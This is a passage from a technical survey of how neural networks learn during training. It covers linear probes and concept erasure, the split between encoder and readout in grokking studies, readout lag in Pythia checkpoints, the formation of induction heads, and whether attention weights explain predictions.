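The main limit of all these methods is that a network may not use the information they decode, as with the sixth frequency in the modular-addition network. The untrained Olmo model is an extreme case, since its hidden states carried information about the altered sentence before the model could perform any task.

One reply is to erase the property and see what breaks. If a probe's direction is w, researchers can replace each hidden state h with

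h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

which removes everything along w. They then fit a new probe, erase its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. If the model now predicts words less well, it was using something in the erased directions.

Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, give a proof and experiments on this point. Removing linguistic information made word prediction worse, and more so when the removed property depended more strongly on the text. They also tested whether probes merely detect leftover information in networks that are larger than necessary. Deleting up to 60% of the weights did little harm to word prediction. When they deleted more, probe scores in most cases fell as prediction got worse.

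This makes it hard to dismiss decodable grammar as a by-product, but it doesn't show that the network computes with grammatical categories. A property that depends strongly on the text shares information with the words, so erasing it also erases part of what the model needs to identify them. Nikoulina and colleagues concede that their result may not seem surprising in hindsight. Erasing an equal number of random directions would at least show how much damage any erasure of that size causes.

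Repeating erasure at every checkpoint could in principle show when a model starts using a property, separately from when the property appears in its representations. Researchers would have to find the directions again each time, since Müller-Eberstein and colleagues warn that shifting representations make this kind of intervention less effective. The probing studies of ALBERT, RoBERTa and BERT did not use erasure, so the training steps they report show when grammar became decodable, and the models may have begun to rely on it at other times.

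## What a model encodes and what its output layer expresses

Researchers can compare a linear probe on the last hidden state with the network's own output layer, because both are linear maps of that state. If the probe gets more held-out inputs right than the network does, the hidden state contained information that the output layer did not use. The comparison helps show which part of the network was limiting test accuracy, and which part changed when accuracy finally rose.

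### Splitting the network at its last layer

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, write a network as

f(x) = W φ(x)

The encoder φ maps an input x to the network's last hidden state. The readout W is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible answer. Training changes both at once.

In the earlier probing example, the "yes" and "no" clusters are centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with scatter of 0.5 in each direction. A readout that uses only the first coordinate is right 97.7% of the time, but adding twice the second coordinate, which is pure noise, lowers this to 81.4%. A network with the noisy readout has a good representation but a badly fitted W, and a probe would reveal this by scoring 16 points higher than the network. If the clusters overlapped heavily, the probe and the network would both do badly, and no change to W would help.

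The comparison is fair only if the probe is trained on the same examples as the network. Chou and colleagues fit the probe on the network's training inputs, with strong weight decay to discourage memorisation, and test it on the network's test inputs.

A probe finds the best readout, so its accuracy doesn't show how many other readouts would work nearly as well. For this, Chou and colleagues use the critical dimension. They project the hidden states onto randomly chosen subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions, and check whether a linear boundary still separates the classes. If p(n) is the probability that it does in n dimensions, and hidden states have N dimensions, then

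N_crit = Σ (1 − p(n)), summed from n = 1 to N

This is roughly the number of dimensions at which separation succeeds half the time. A low value means even crude readouts would work. In the two-cluster example, we can keep the scatter in the first coordinate at 0.5, vary it in the second, and classify the points along a direction 60 degrees away from the best one.

| Scatter in second coordinate | Accuracy, best direction | Accuracy, 60° away |
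|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | 97.7% | 61.2% |

An ideal probe gives all three representations the same score, while the critical dimension gets worse from the top row to the bottom.

Their other measure is kernel-label alignment. For each pair of inputs, they compute the dot product K_ij = φ(x_i) · φ(x_j), and set Y_ij to 1 if the two inputs have the same answer and 0 otherwise. After centring both matrices, the score is

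⟨K, Y⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖Y‖)

where ⟨K, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is high when inputs with the same answer have similar hidden states. K is also the last layer's part of the neural tangent kernel, which records how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an idealised case with a frozen encoder, higher alignment means that a fresh readout would start to learn faster.

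### Hidden states before grokking

Chou and colleagues trained small transformers and multi-layer perceptrons on three tasks: addition modulo 113, permutation composition, and sparse parity. In permutation composition, the network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. In sparse parity, the input is 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, but the network isn't told which three.

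The researchers defined the start of grokking as the point where test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum. For sparse parity, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, they used 60% accuracy instead. By then, the critical dimension had completed roughly 20 to 80% of its total fall on training inputs and 5 to 50% on test inputs, depending on the task and architecture. In the multi-layer perceptron that learned permutations, the critical dimension fell gradually throughout training.

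The figures for test inputs are better evidence, because training inputs can become easier to separate when the network memorises them, which doesn't help with new inputs. The lowest figure, 5%, is close to no early progress. One of the averages also includes runs that don't belong in it, because only one of the three sparse-parity transformers clearly grokked.

These percentages also depend on the choice of scale. For pairs of classes, the critical dimension is 2 divided by manifold capacity, another common measure. If the critical dimension falls from 40 to 20 before grokking and then to 4, 56% of the fall comes before grokking. Capacity then rises from 0.05 to 0.1 before grokking and then to 0.5, so only 11% of its rise comes before grokking. This may help explain why *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues, 2024) reports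 that capacity rose rapidly just as the networks grokked, while Chou and colleagues describe the improvement as gradual. Both papers link test performance to the geometry of the hidden states, but whether the change looks gradual or sudden depends partly on the measure used.

Chou and colleagues also found that kernel-label alignment was higher on training inputs than on test ones. In the permutation example, the difference peaked around the time the network had fitted its training data, then shrank to nearly zero as test accuracy rose. They conclude that before grokking, the readout learns in a direction biased toward the training data.

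The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because its formula doesn't include W. The difference shows only that the encoder groups training inputs by answer better than it groups test inputs, which would push W toward fitting the training data. The comparison networks, which didn't grok and had a much smaller difference, also had more training data in most cases (75% of all pairs instead of 42% for the permutation example). More data alone would probably narrow the difference.

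### The lazy-to-rich account

Chou and colleagues present their results as a correction to Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In "lazy" training, the weights θ move so little from their starting values θ₀ that the network behaves like its linear approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In "lazy" training, the gradients at the initial parameters θ₀ act as fixed features, and the network only learns how to combine them. In "rich" training, the features change too. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its training data using its initial features, and only learns features that generalise after the training loss is already low. They expect generalisation to be delayed when the initial features match the task poorly, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalise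 eventually but not so much that test loss tracks training loss.

This account has several strengths. It identifies conditions that researchers can manipulate, and Kumar and colleagues support it with evidence from handwritten digits, one-layer transformers and networks that learn to imitate other networks. It also covers cases that weight decay can't explain, such as Kumar and colleagues' main example, a two-layer network that learns a polynomial by plain gradient descent and groks without regularisation. Chou and colleagues note that Kumar's team also got modular addition to grok without weight decay, and that the weights grew during the transition.

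Read strictly, the account implies that no features change before grokking starts, which is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that the neural tangent kernel moved well away from its initial state before test performance improved, and the early fall in critical dimension is further evidence of early change. These findings are still compatible with a weaker version, in which features change a little early on and the changes that matter for new inputs come later. A kernel can move a long way without improving performance on new inputs, and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) distinguishes a kernel that has left its initial state from one that has acquired content relevant to the task.

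Experiments that make a network lazier also tend to change other things. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that the effects of the usual laziness setting can be confounded with those of other hyperparameters, which limits how far the lazy-to-rich interpretation applies. Chou and colleagues, for example, multiply the initial readout by a constant and divide the learning rate by the same constant. Their paper describes large values of the constant as making training richer in one appendix and lazier in another. The latter matches Kumar's theory.

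A model simple enough to solve on paper suggests that the two camps may be describing much the same process. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) give each input one weak feature that always reveals the answer and many noise features that don't. The weights on the noise features settle quickly and fit much of the training data. The coefficient θ on the useful feature grows roughly in proportion to its own size until it nears its limit, so it is growing from the start but looks sudden when it finally becomes large. Test accuracy is

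Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

where w holds the weights on the noise features and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With θ = 0.9 and ‖w‖ = 1, the network has nearly learned the useful feature, whose ideal coefficient is 1, but gets only 82% of new inputs right. It reaches 95% only when θ is 1.64 times ‖w‖. When there are almost as many noise features as training examples, the noise weights take a long time to shrink, and the network can therefore learn the right feature well before it generalises.

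### Grokking with fixed features

Grokking can also happen when the representation never changes. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves this for ridge regression with fewer examples than features. Ridge regression fits a linear function θ · φ(x) with a fixed representation φ and a penalty λ on large weights.

Minimizing the training error changes θ only along directions that appear in the training examples. The rest of θ keeps its random initial values, which have no effect on the training inputs but add errors on new ones. Only weight decay shrinks this part, multiplying it by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate.

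Suppose the correct answer is always zero, and there are 100 examples with 1,000 random features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0001. Using the rates that Xu and colleagues derive, we estimate that training error falls below 0.01 within about 500 steps. The 900 directions that the examples don't cover contribute a test error of 0.9 × (1 − 0.0001)^(2t) after t steps. This is still about 0.8 at step 500 and reaches 0.01 at about step 22,500. If λ is ten times smaller, it reaches 0.01 at about step 225,000. The delay was also inversely proportional to weight decay in their experiments. A two-layer network also grokked when they froze its random first layer and trained only the output weights.

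In these examples φ is identical at every checkpoint, so the critical dimension would stay constant throughout training. A regularised probe that started from small weights could generalise long before the model did. So a delayed jump in test accuracy is not by itself evidence that a network has learned new features.

Modular addition may not work the same way, since the embeddings in those networks visibly change. Xu and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet proved, from start to finish, that a lazy-to-rich transition produces grokking. One of the closest attempts is *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Xu and colleagues object that its proof guarantees only that training approaches a point that meets the necessary conditions for an optimum, and such a point may not be the best solution.

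### Digits that seemed to grok

The split between encoder and readout also helps researchers check claims of grokking on realistic data. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark reported grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when they enlarged the initial weights and trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Chou and colleagues repeated this with initial weights six times the usual size and 200,000 passes through the data.

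The network ended at about 80% test accuracy, although a support vector machine classifier easily gets close to 98%. Before the late improvement, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, so the readout was overfitting. Probe accuracy was also falling and the critical dimension was rising. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, neither the delay nor these warning signs appeared.

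Chou and colleagues call this a readout artefact, but the fall in probe accuracy means that the encoder was also getting worse, so the late rise in test accuracy followed damage done by the training method itself. The comparison with the support vector machine is weaker than it looks because they don't say how many images it was trained on. If it had all 60,000, much of the difference could come from the amount of data.

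They found a similar problem in an image classifier trained with some deliberately wrong labels, whose test accuracy rose, fell and then rose again. A probe scored on the correct labels did better than the network, because the network's output layer was partly fitting the wrong labels.

### The keys to the cabinet

In a language model, W is the unembedding matrix. *Learning to Read Out* examines how it affects the apparent timing of learning in Pythia. The logit of a token is the dot product of the hidden state h and that token's row w in the readout. Between two checkpoints, it changes by

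Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

Here Δh · w is the part due to the hidden state alone, h · Δw is the part due to the readout alone, and Δh · Δw is nonzero only if both change. The model's output shows only the sum of these three terms.

The paper's example is the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". At step 1,000, Pythia-1B scored "is" higher than "are". When the researchers passed the hidden state from step 1,000 through the final checkpoint's readout, "are" scored higher.

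An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let h = (1, 2), where the first coordinate represents a plural subject and the second something irrelevant. The model chooses "are" if h · d is positive, where d is the output layer's row for "are" minus its row for "is". Early in training, d is (0.2, −0.3), so h · d = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and the model chooses "is". Later, d is (0.9, −0.1), so h · d = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the model chooses "are", though h hasn't changed.

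Now suppose h has also moved, to (1.5, 2). The final margin is 1.15, an increase of 1.55. The change in the hidden state alone accounts for 0.10 of this, the change in the readout alone for 1.10, and their interaction for 0.35. The first coordinate of h was already positive at the start, but anyone who saw only the outputs might say that the model had since learned that "keys" is plural.

Across 320 sentences of this type, the step-1,000 hidden states gave the right verb 80.0% of the time with their own readout and 92.5% with the final one. But when the researchers rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depends on the exact coordinates of the final readout, and we can't simply attribute it to better knowledge of "is" and "are". However, the rotation has to fit about 50,000 rows at once, so it may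 misplace the rows for these two verbs.

The evidence from ordinary next-word prediction is more robust. The step-1,000 readout lowered the loss on step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats and on step-512 states by 0.15 nats. Even after similar rotations, the early states did best with a later readout. But these averages cover Wikipedia text in nine languages, and only 2.3% of the predictions were in English. For step-256 states, the best available readout lowered the loss by 2.54 nats on Thai but only 0.05 on English, so the step-256 readout was barely behind on English.

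### Availability and native expression

To measure what the hidden states contain, the researchers fitted probes to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. They call the probes' accuracy "availability". "Native expression" is how often the model's own readout scores the correct verb above the incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model and example | Probe, untrained | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 | Own readout, end |
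|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B, "The judge by the street" | 53% | 98% | 48% | 93% | 97% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

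At step 512, the probe usually classified the subject correctly as singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was no better than chance. The probe used the hidden state at the last word, such as "cabinet", so the model had already carried information about "keys" across the sentence. The last row of the table is an exception, since the probe for gender and the model's choice of pronoun improved together.

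Readout lag can't fully explain the agreement results. The researchers also applied readouts from other intermediate checkpoints to the step-512 hidden states, and even the best stayed near chance on the "keys" sentences. The hidden states probably had to change as well before those readouts could use the information. The researchers also couldn't measure how long the delay lasted, because native expression had risen by step 1,000 and Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

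Some gaps never closed. For sentences like "The author that admires the senators", the probe on the 6.9B model ended at 100% and the model's own readout at 75%. The largest gaps were in comparisons such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", where the probe also reached 100% and the model 63%. These gaps are weak evidence that the model computed the comparison, because a probe on the untrained network already scored 86%, probably by learning each number's value from its token.

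Native expression is also an easier test than producing the right word. In the "author" sentences, the 6.9B model scored the correct verb above the incorrect one 75% of the time, but the correct verb was never the highest-scoring token overall.

### A faster or slower readout

The researchers trained three models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens to test whether it matters how fast the readout learns. The models had the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, and differed only in the readout's learning rate. The researchers tracked the readout's development with a sparse dictionary of its weights, and measured availability with a probe for how common the next token is.

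| Readout learning rate | Median step at which readout features peak | Probe no longer ahead of the model by | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | step 2,048 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 64 | step 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 32 | step 1,024 | 3.369 |

At steps 256 and 512, the probe's lead was largest in the model with the slowest readout and smallest in the one with the fastest. In the slow model, the step-512 readout lowered the loss on step-256 hidden states by 0.91 nats. In the fast model, each checkpoint's own readout worked best.

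At step 128, the fast model's loss was 1.20 nats lower than the standard model's and 2.08 nats lower than the slow model's, but by the end of training all three were within 0.04 nats of each other. Comparing the training methods only at step 128 would therefore greatly overstate the fast model's lasting advantage.

This is the best evidence that the readout affects the timing, because the researchers changed its learning rate directly. But the gradients that train the encoder pass through W, so a faster readout also changes the hidden states, and the experiment doesn't completely isolate the readout. They ran each setting only once. The readout also held about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. The probe measured a very simple property, which may not behave like grammar.

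### Dates from outputs and from the logit lens

Dating learning by a model's answers gives the point at which the hidden state and the readout together became good enough. For simple agreement in Pythia, the hidden states held the information by step 512 and nearly all the answers were right by step 2,000, a difference of about 1% of training. A delay this short couldn't explain why RoBERTa took more than half of its training to answer factual questions well. The delay was much longer for the "author" sentences, though, so comparing grammar probes with factual answers is still not a like-for-like comparison.

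The logit lens applies the readout to hidden states from earlier layers to see which word scores highest, and it has the same problem. If researchers use each checkpoint's own readout, a change over time may come from the layer they are studying or from W. Using the final readout for every checkpoint keeps W fixed, but hidden states from early checkpoints may not match its coordinates, as the rotation test showed. A single unusual checkpoint can also give misleading results. For Pythia-1B hidden states from step 47,000, the loss was 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The released step-116,000 readout appears to be faulty.

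*Learning to Read Out* recommends reporting a probe's score alongside the model's own accuracy, the probe's score before training, and the results of several readouts on the same hidden states. This matters most early in training, when the readout changes fastest (between about steps 500 and 1,600 in Pythia). That period overlaps with the rise in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues observed, which would begin at about step 1,200 on Pythia's scale. Their in-context learning score is computed from the loss, which depends on the readout. Attention patterns are computed without the readout, so researchers can use them to date the formation of induction heads without this problem.

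## Attention patterns and the formation of induction heads

Attention weights show how strongly a head draws on each token position. Researchers can compute them at any checkpoint by running text through the model, without fitting a probe. In studies of training, researchers have used attention weights mostly to determine when induction heads form.

### How a head computes its weights

At each position j, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query q_j, a key k_j and a value v_j. The attention weight from position i to position j is

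a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over position i and every position before it. If three positions have scores of 3, 1 and 0 after the division by √d, for example, their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head then adds

W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j

to the residual stream at position i, where W_O is a fourth learned matrix. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the values and W_O determine what the head writes. An attention pattern, which is the full table of weights for one text, covers only the queries and keys.

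### A circuit of two heads

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses the sequence "A 0 B 1 A" as an example. The right continuation is 0, because 0 followed A the first time. A transformer can predict this with two heads in different layers.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one just before it, and copies what it finds there into the residual stream. The second position now holds "0" together with the information that A came before it. The fourth holds "1" and the information that B came before it.
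2. An induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, A, and compares it with keys that describe each position's previous token. The second position matches, so the head attends there and copies the "0" to the output.

One ordinary layer is not enough, because at that stage the hidden state for "0" contains no information about the A before it. Olsson and colleagues describe another version of the circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this version, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the later head attends to the position after that one.

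### Scoring a head

Singh and colleagues measure a head's induction strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", this is the fifth token's attention weight on the second token minus its weight on the fourth. The weights below are invented.

| Head | to A | to 0 | to B | to 1 | to itself | Induction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
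| No preference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Attends to any label | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Induction head | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The second head has learned to attend to labels, but it scores the same as one that has learned nothing. A curve of induction strength can therefore stay flat while a head learns part of the task.

For language models, the usual measure is the prefix-matching score. Researchers take a sequence of n random tokens, repeat it, and average the attention that each token in the second copy pays to the token that followed its first appearance:

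(1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed from i = n + 1 to 2n

Random tokens matter because in ordinary text a head might attend to a likely next word for other reasons. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) used up to 50 tokens repeated twice. It also showed that the score means little for models with very short contexts. With a context of four tokens, a head needs a score of 0.72 to stand out from random attention, compared with 0.16 for a context of 16.

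Olsson and colleagues require a second property, copying, meaning the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Some heads in their larger models scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right token but make the model less likely to predict it, so they are not induction heads, although their attention patterns look the same.

### The phase change

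In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, prefix-matching scores rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In-context learning improved sharply in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. They call these simultaneous changes the phase change. The models gained more than 75% of their final in-context learning score during this period. One-layer models had neither induction heads nor the bump.

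The smallest models, with up to six layers, went through the change earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, so the learning-rate schedule may have affected when they changed.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn a general ability to combine heads across layers at this point in training, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. They therefore collected several kinds of evidence and rated how well each supports the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning.

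| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| Reverse-engineering the weights | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
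| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy |

For the architectural experiment, they gave each head a trainable number s between 0 and 1 and replaced its keys with

s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

Each key now includes some information about the previous token, so a head can perform induction without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that the induction mechanism is sufficient for the jump, at least in small models. It doesn't rule out that larger models use other mechanisms as well.

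To test whether heads matter once they have formed, the researchers removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times across models and checkpoints. They ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the saved patterns held fixed. This measures the effect of the information the head passes on, excluding its effect on where later heads attend. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

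The evidence is much weaker for the large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on them, partly because of the compute required. They also saved checkpoints only each time the number of training steps doubled. The four smaller models in this group have checkpoints at 2.1 billion, 4.3 billion and 8.6 billion tokens, only one of which falls inside the window. With so few checkpoints, it would be hard to say which of two changes came first.

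Few-shot performance, which their in-context learning score doesn't measure, may depend more on a different kind of head, called a function-vector head.

### Changing how the heads form

Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. To find out what causes the heads to form, researchers have to change the training process.

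*Patterning* (2026) varied the weight given during training to tokens that complete a repeated pattern. Suppressing those tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Increasing their weight made the heads form sooner and with higher prefix-matching scores, and models often developed three induction heads instead of one or two.

The sudden jump in score doesn't seem to require special data at that point in training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training samples contributed most to induction heads and finds them spread evenly over training. Samples from before or after the jump worked well when moved into the window where it occurs, and the heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in that window masked. The timing of the jump is therefore a poor guide to when the model received the relevant examples.

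Singh and colleagues changed the network's activity instead. They trained transformers with two attention layers on prompts containing two handwritten characters, each with a label, followed by one of the characters again. The labels were random in every prompt, so the network had to use the prompt to work out the repeated character's label. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the prompt, getting about 50% right. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99%.

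Their explanation is that several components had to develop together. In the simplest case, a network has to make the product of three numbers a, b and c equal 1, with loss ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent pushes a upward at a rate of

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because b and c are still too small for a change in a to make much difference. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, 90 times as fast. When all three numbers are learned together, the loss stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly. If b and c are fixed at 1, a approaches its target smoothly, with no plateau.

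Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to the induction circuit, using a method called clamping. Throughout training, they replaced the output of some components with what a perfect version would produce and let the network learn the rest.

| Clamped from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar plateau and drop |
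| The whole previous-token step | Shorter drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Small plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Close to a smooth curve |
| Everything except copying | Smooth curve |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden change. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, another matches the query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. When the researchers increased the number of possible labels, copying became much harder to learn, but matching did not. This is the most useful result, because earlier research had concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy. Adding more kinds of character made matching harder to learn instead. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network's loss, so the timing of the drop alone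 couldn't have shown which subcircuit was responsible.

Clamping gives much stronger causal evidence than comparing saved checkpoints, but researchers must already know the circuit to build perfect versions of its parts. These results also come from a two-layer network trained on an artificial task.

### Three numbers out of nineteen

A simpler version of the task allows mathematical analysis. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give a two-layer network N pairs of items and labels, then repeat one item and ask for its label. If each item is a vector of D numbers, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. They prove that training moves these weights along only 19 directions, whatever D and N are.

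The proof relies on symmetry. Items, labels and position markers are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all the items leaves the data distribution unchanged. The average gradient must therefore also stay the same under rotation, which restricts each block of weights to zero or a combination of the identity matrix and one fixed matrix used in the position markers. This leaves 3 adjustable numbers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. Unlike real training, the proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every step uses the entire data distribution. However, in an experiment with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the final weights had the predicted structure.

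Only three of the 19 numbers grew large: α, which makes each label attend to the item before it; β, which makes the repeated item attend to the matching label; and γ, which sends that label to the output. These numbers correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues isolated. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the network learned in nearly the same way and slightly faster.

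Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the numbers always pass one half in the order γ, β, α. An untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the prompt, including the right label, so the output layer can start learning immediately. It learns in time proportional to N. The second layer then learns from a very weak signal, in time proportional to N², and attention to the previous item follows quickly.

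In this model, clear attention to the previous item appears last, although it is the first step of the finished circuit. This fits Singh's finding that supplying perfect previous-token attention from the start did little to change the sudden drop. Neither result shows that large language models follow the same order.

### Predicting the step

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text. They fitted three straight segments to each model's prefix-matching curve and took the first bend as the point of emergence. Across 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, this was approximately

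U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of steps, B the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference.

When the batch size doubles, induction heads emerge after about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens, because each step covers twice as many tokens.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts are a number of steps multiplied by the same B and C, which vary greatly between models. A fairer test is to predict the step for models left out of the fit, where the formula still explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. Repeating six of the training setups with three random seeds each gave similar results, although the exponent for batch size changed from 0.37 to 0.47.

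For Pythia, the formula gives step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens, well before the window observed by Olsson and colleagues, which corresponds to steps 1,200 to 2,400. The difference may arise partly because the first bend marks the beginning of the rise. The formula also seems to fit their models poorly. It would put emergence in their small models at about 0.4 billion tokens, compared with the 1 to 3 billion they observed, but those models had much longer contexts than any used to fit the formula, and their learning rate increased more slowly.

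Measurements on Pythia itself support a date before step 1,200. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu measured each head's selectivity, which is its attention to the correct token divided by what it would be if spread evenly, and counted a head as part of the induction circuit at a selectivity of 50. In Pythia 1B, the head that ended up strongest scored 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000, the next checkpoint in the main series, so Xu dates induction to about 6 billion tokens. That later date reflects the choice of checkpoints, because a separate test of the scoring method in the same paper included step 1,000, where at least one head already scored 125.

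This problem is worse for other models. The first available checkpoint of OLMoE, a related model from the Allen Institute, comes after 20 billion tokens, by which point induction heads have already formed.

Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed in fewer steps when contexts were longer, but in Muşat's model longer contexts make them take longer to form. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study of artificial recall tasks. A longer context in natural text gives the model more tokens per step and more repeated word pairs to learn from, while in an artificial task it mostly adds wrong answers to choose from. The same explanation probably applies to Muşat's result.

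They also controlled how often a token reappeared in the text (frequency) and how often the same token followed it again (reliability). Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 90%, but not when the two values were swapped, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. Frequent repetition apparently doesn't make up for low reliability.

### Whether attention explains anything

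A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on a head's output. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose value is 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 to one whose value is 1. The first contributes 0.009 to the output and the second contributes 0.1, about 11 times as much. If two positions have the same value, swapping their weights doesn't change the output.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against treating attention weights as explanations for a model's predictions. They tested text-processing networks on a range of tasks and found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. They also shuffled the weights and, separately, searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged. Very different attention patterns often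 gave equivalent predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must involve the whole model. Changing a trained network's attention weights shows that other patterns could give the same answer, but not that training would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter tried training networks to make the same predictions with different attention. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that this proved difficult and depended on the task. They also put learned attention weights into a simpler network and froze them. That network did better than one that learned its own, so the original weights contained useful information. The alternative patterns did poorly on this test.

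On some datasets, however, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention explained very little there. The reply therefore supports using attention weights as possible evidence, to be checked case by case. Both papers studied recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, so their results don't apply directly to transformers.

Attention patterns in transformers are further complicated by attention sinks, where heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Xu reports that 58% of heads in Pythia 1B and 81% in OLMo 1B did this by the end of training. In OLMo 1B, the share jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, after more than ten times as much training as the induction circuit took to form. A researcher who looked only for sudden changes in attention patterns could easily mistake this jump for the model acquiring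 a new ability.

### How removing heads changes the verdict

Ablation can show that an attention pattern matters more or less than it seems to, but removing heads one at a time underestimates the importance of heads that duplicate each other's work. In Singh's trained network, several of the eight heads in the second layer had strong induction patterns. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head hardly affected it. Yet when the researchers kept the strongest head and removed the others, accuracy was still about 98%, and some of the weaker heads also did well alone.

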